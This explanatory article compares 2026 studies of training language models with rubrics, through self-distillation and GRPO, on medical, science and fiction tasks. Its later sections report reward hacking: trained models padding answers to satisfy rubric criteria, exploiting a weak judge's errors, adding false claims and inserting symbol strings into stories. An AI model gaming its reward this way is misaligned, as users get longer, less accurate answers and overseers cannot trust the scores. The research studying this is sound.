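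Unlike a user's comment, a rubric exists before the student writes anything, so developers can reuse it on every new answer. But it doesn't point to a fault in any of them, so the self-teacher has to work out where the letter departs from the criteria.

Three teams published versions of this between June and August 2026. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) took rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to write the rubrics, a method they call Rubric-Conditioned Self-Distillation. Bablani and colleagues used the physicians' criteria from HealthBench without weights, sorted into what the response should and should not do.

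| | Rezaei and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Bablani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-teacher | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen, or a slow-moving average of the student |
| Models | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Mainly Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training questions | 12,519 medical and 19,806 science | About 30,000 science | 2,000 health; 1,000 science in a second study |
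| Self-distillation against GRPO with rubrics | Gains of 6.1 and 5.9 points in medicine, 4.9 and 4.5 in science | Average scores of 70.6 and 69.6 | Ahead by 0.02 to 0.10 on HealthBench |

The largest lead comes from Bablani and colleagues. HealthBench scores run up to 1, and these are the best results for each method:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO with rubric | Self-distillation with reference answer | Self-distillation with rubric |
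|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.213 |

Self-distillation needed one answer per question, whereas GRPO needed eight. GRPO also had the advantage of training against GPT-4.1, which later graded the test. But self-distillation's 0.10 lead over GRPO was on Llama, which GRPO had made worse than the untrained model. Self-distillation improved on the untrained Llama by 0.07. With the smaller Qwen model, it led GRPO by only 0.02, and differences below about 0.01 could be noise. The team trained each version only once.

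Rezaei and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B on HealthBench, where GRPO came out ahead, with a gain of 9.4 points against 6.6. They used different training questions and trained GRPO far more, with five passes through 12,519 prompts and 16 answers to each. In Bablani and colleagues' study, GRPO stopped improving after just 50 updates, so part of the lead they found may reflect weak GRPO runs.

Rezaei and colleagues interpret their averages as a tie between GRPO and self-distillation. They see self-distillation's main benefit as needing no calls to the judge, whereas GRPO needed about a million for the medical questions alone. A better judge changed the result in one subject. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, by 39.2% to 35.9%.

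They also measured how much of the rubric's effect rem​ains when the models no longer see it. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised the models' scores by 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. After training, without the rubric, the models kept roughly 20% of that gain in medicine and 11% in science. Some loss is unavoidable because rubrics can include details that apply to only one question. For example, a rubric that mentions 150 units of bicarbonate improves the answer to that question, but the student can't infer the corresponding number for the next patient from it.

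### Does it have to be the right rubric?

Gu and colleagues ran the test missing from the work on users' replies by giving the self-teacher a rubric for a different question. Across six science benchmarks, Qwen3 8B averaged 65.9 before training, 70.6 after training with its own generated rubrics, and 70.0 after training with the mismatched rubrics. So 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained did not depend on having the right criteria.

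The researchers suggest that the self-teacher corrects bad criteria by consulting the reference answer, but by their own description it is given only the question and the rubric. A simpler explanation is that any list of demands for clear derivations and correct units makes a model answer more carefully, and the student learns to do the same. This would be consistent with Adhinarta and colleagues' result with unrelated solutions in mathematics.

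The right rubrics may also help simply because some contain the answer. One criterion for a chemistry question requires the response to state a final volume of 133.04 cm³. The generated rubrics seem to do this less, but one includes the formula that the student is supposed to derive.

### Why not show the self-teacher a good answer?

If a question has many good answers, a reference answer is only one of them. Suppose the self-teacher sees an example letter that opens, "There is no easy way to say this." It will assign those words a high probability. If the student's letter opens differently, the example gives it little guidance on what should come next. A written criterion such as "Says what the writer did" applies to either letter.

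Bablani and colleagues tested this explanation on 423 health questions. For each, they had a reference answer and several others that also met the criteria, 3,352 in all. With the reference answer in its prompt, the self-teacher gave that answer's tokens, on average, about 3.3 times the probability it gave the other answers' tokens. With the rubric in its prompt instead, the ratio was about 0.5. Seeing the reference answer rather than the rubric therefore made the self-teacher favor that answer 6.5 times as strongly, even though the others were also good.

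The advantage disappeared when the student trained on the self-teacher's answers instead of its own. Qwen2.5 7B then scored 0.154 with rubrics and 0.156 with reference answers, both below the untrained model's 0.169. The rubric helps because it provides useful information about whatever the student writes.

Rezaei and colleagues compared the rubric with an answer that the same model had written while looking at the rubric. Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.8% when trained with the rubric and 34.0% when trained with the answer. A single answer may leave out some criteria, and it adds quirks of phrasing.

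These results cover questions whose many acceptable answers share a core of facts. Bablani and colleagues name creative writing as a next step, and warn that the ordering may not hold if the rubric is poor or if the final evaluation rewards something else.

### Adding criteria as the model learns

The best evidence on writing comes from reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They first showed that when they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving by that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 updates and then fell.

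Their method therefore starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 updates until there are 13. Later criteria include believable characters, pacing and dialogue, and the last is originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so when the fifth is added, each of the other four gets an eighth of the weight.

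For each criterion, the judge compares eight stories in pairs instead of scoring them individually, and a story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. If the policy learns a trick that would raise every story's individual score, the average reward still stays at one half.

FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories, shows how much each change contributed. These are win rates against the untrained model:

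| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a score | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs accounts for most of the improvement. Adding criteria gradually contributed 4.3 points when the judge compared pairs and nothing when it gave scores. A FictionBench run uses only 40 pairs of stories, so 4.3 points corresponds to fewer than two pairs. The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

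Other signs suggest that the gradual method limits overfitting. Training with a fixed rubric and scores made the stories more repetitive, and in places the model inserted strings of symbols into the prose. The gradual method made the stories less repetitive than the untrained model's.

On HealthBench, the pattern was reversed. Adding criteria gradually raised the gain from 8.3 to 13.4 points even with ordinary scores, and comparing pairs added only 1.2 more. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without comparing it to another answer. The clarity of a plot is more a matter of degree, and is easier to judge with two stories side by side. Results from medicine may therefore not carry over to matters of taste.

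### Do human readers agree?

Motwani and colleagues also had three professional annotators each read 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on about 71% of the pairs, and their kappa was 0.55, which is moderate and typical for fiction. The annotators did not systematically favour longer stories.

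The annotators noticed a clear improvement, and their verdict is close to GPT-5.2's. But they compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so their votes don't show that adding criteria gradually beats a fixed rubric. The study also has no self-distilled model. And the annotators were judging stories that nobody had asked for, whereas a person who asks a model to write an apology to a friend knows the friend who will read it.

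A single judge's rubric scores can also disagree with its preferences. On another writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's in 59.2% of comparisons. When it scored each story separately against a rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the untrained model 40.8.

The studies of rubrics in self-distillation rely on language models for their verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models agree with medical and science experts on whether an answer meets a criterion about as well as the experts agree with one another. This is some evidence that models can apply criteria reliably, but it doesn't show that the criteria are well chosen.

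### What the list leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using a strong judge, and then had three frontier models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics may explain this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be misleading, bloated or irrelevant. However, the study shows only a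 correlation and did not test rubrics that give more weight to faults.

Language models may not be good at predicting mistakes either. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about mistakes from their generated rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%.

The judge can also be at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to GPT-4o-mini as the judge. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these judgments early in training on medical questions and 65% later. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of GPT-4o-mini's errors, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, as if "I'm so sorry about the camera" explained what had happened to the camera.

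Self-distillation avoids the training judge's errors, and it seems to cause less padding than GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the medical claims in Qwen2.5 7B's answers. Before training, an answer made about 16 claims, of which about 5 (30.5%) were false. After GRPO, it made 38 claims, of which about 17 (45.1%) were false. After self-distillation, it made 26, of which about 9 (35.1%) were false. The self-teacher still draws on everything else the model has learned about good answers, which may limit the padding. But the rise from 5 to 9 false claims suggests that self-distillation also sacrifices some accuracy to cover the criteria.

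Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random at each step, so that the policy never trains on the same list twice. It checks for reward hacking by having a stronger judge apply the same criteria, which can reveal the original judge's mistakes but not a criterion missing from the rubric. When Motwani and colleagues tried dropping criteria at random for fiction, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, but their own method did better.

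### Whose criteria?

Bablani and colleagues use HealthBench's rubrics for both training and final scoring in their main experiments. The test questions are new, but physicians wrote both sets of rubrics. Motwani and colleagues likewise built their health criteria largely from HealthBench's rubrics. A higher score shows that a model has learned what these physicians tend to look for, which is valuable in medicine, but not that patients understood the answers better or found them kinder.

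The preferences behind the criteria are easier to see in fiction. Under the 13 criteria, the model should show feelings instead of stating them, avoid moralising, and leave the reader with lingering curiosity. Many teachers of creative writing would agree, but a parent who wants a bedtime story with a plain moral would not. At least the parent can read the list and cross out a line, which is impossible with a reward model trained on thousands of votes. Two people who disagree about an apology can also argue about whether the friend's feelings should count for 3 points or 1.

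Writing a criterion down doesn't always make it checkable. To decide whether a letter apologizing for losing a friend's camera "sounds warm", the judge still has to form an opinion of the whole letter. "Acknowledges the friend's feelings" is easier to mark, but "I understand that you may be upset" meets it and can make an apology worse. A developer could require the letter to mention something specific that the camera meant to the friend, but a model that doesn't know may make up a detail, such as a holiday. Each criterion is easier to check than the one before, but none of them tests whether the letter addresses the fact that this is the second camera the writer has lost.
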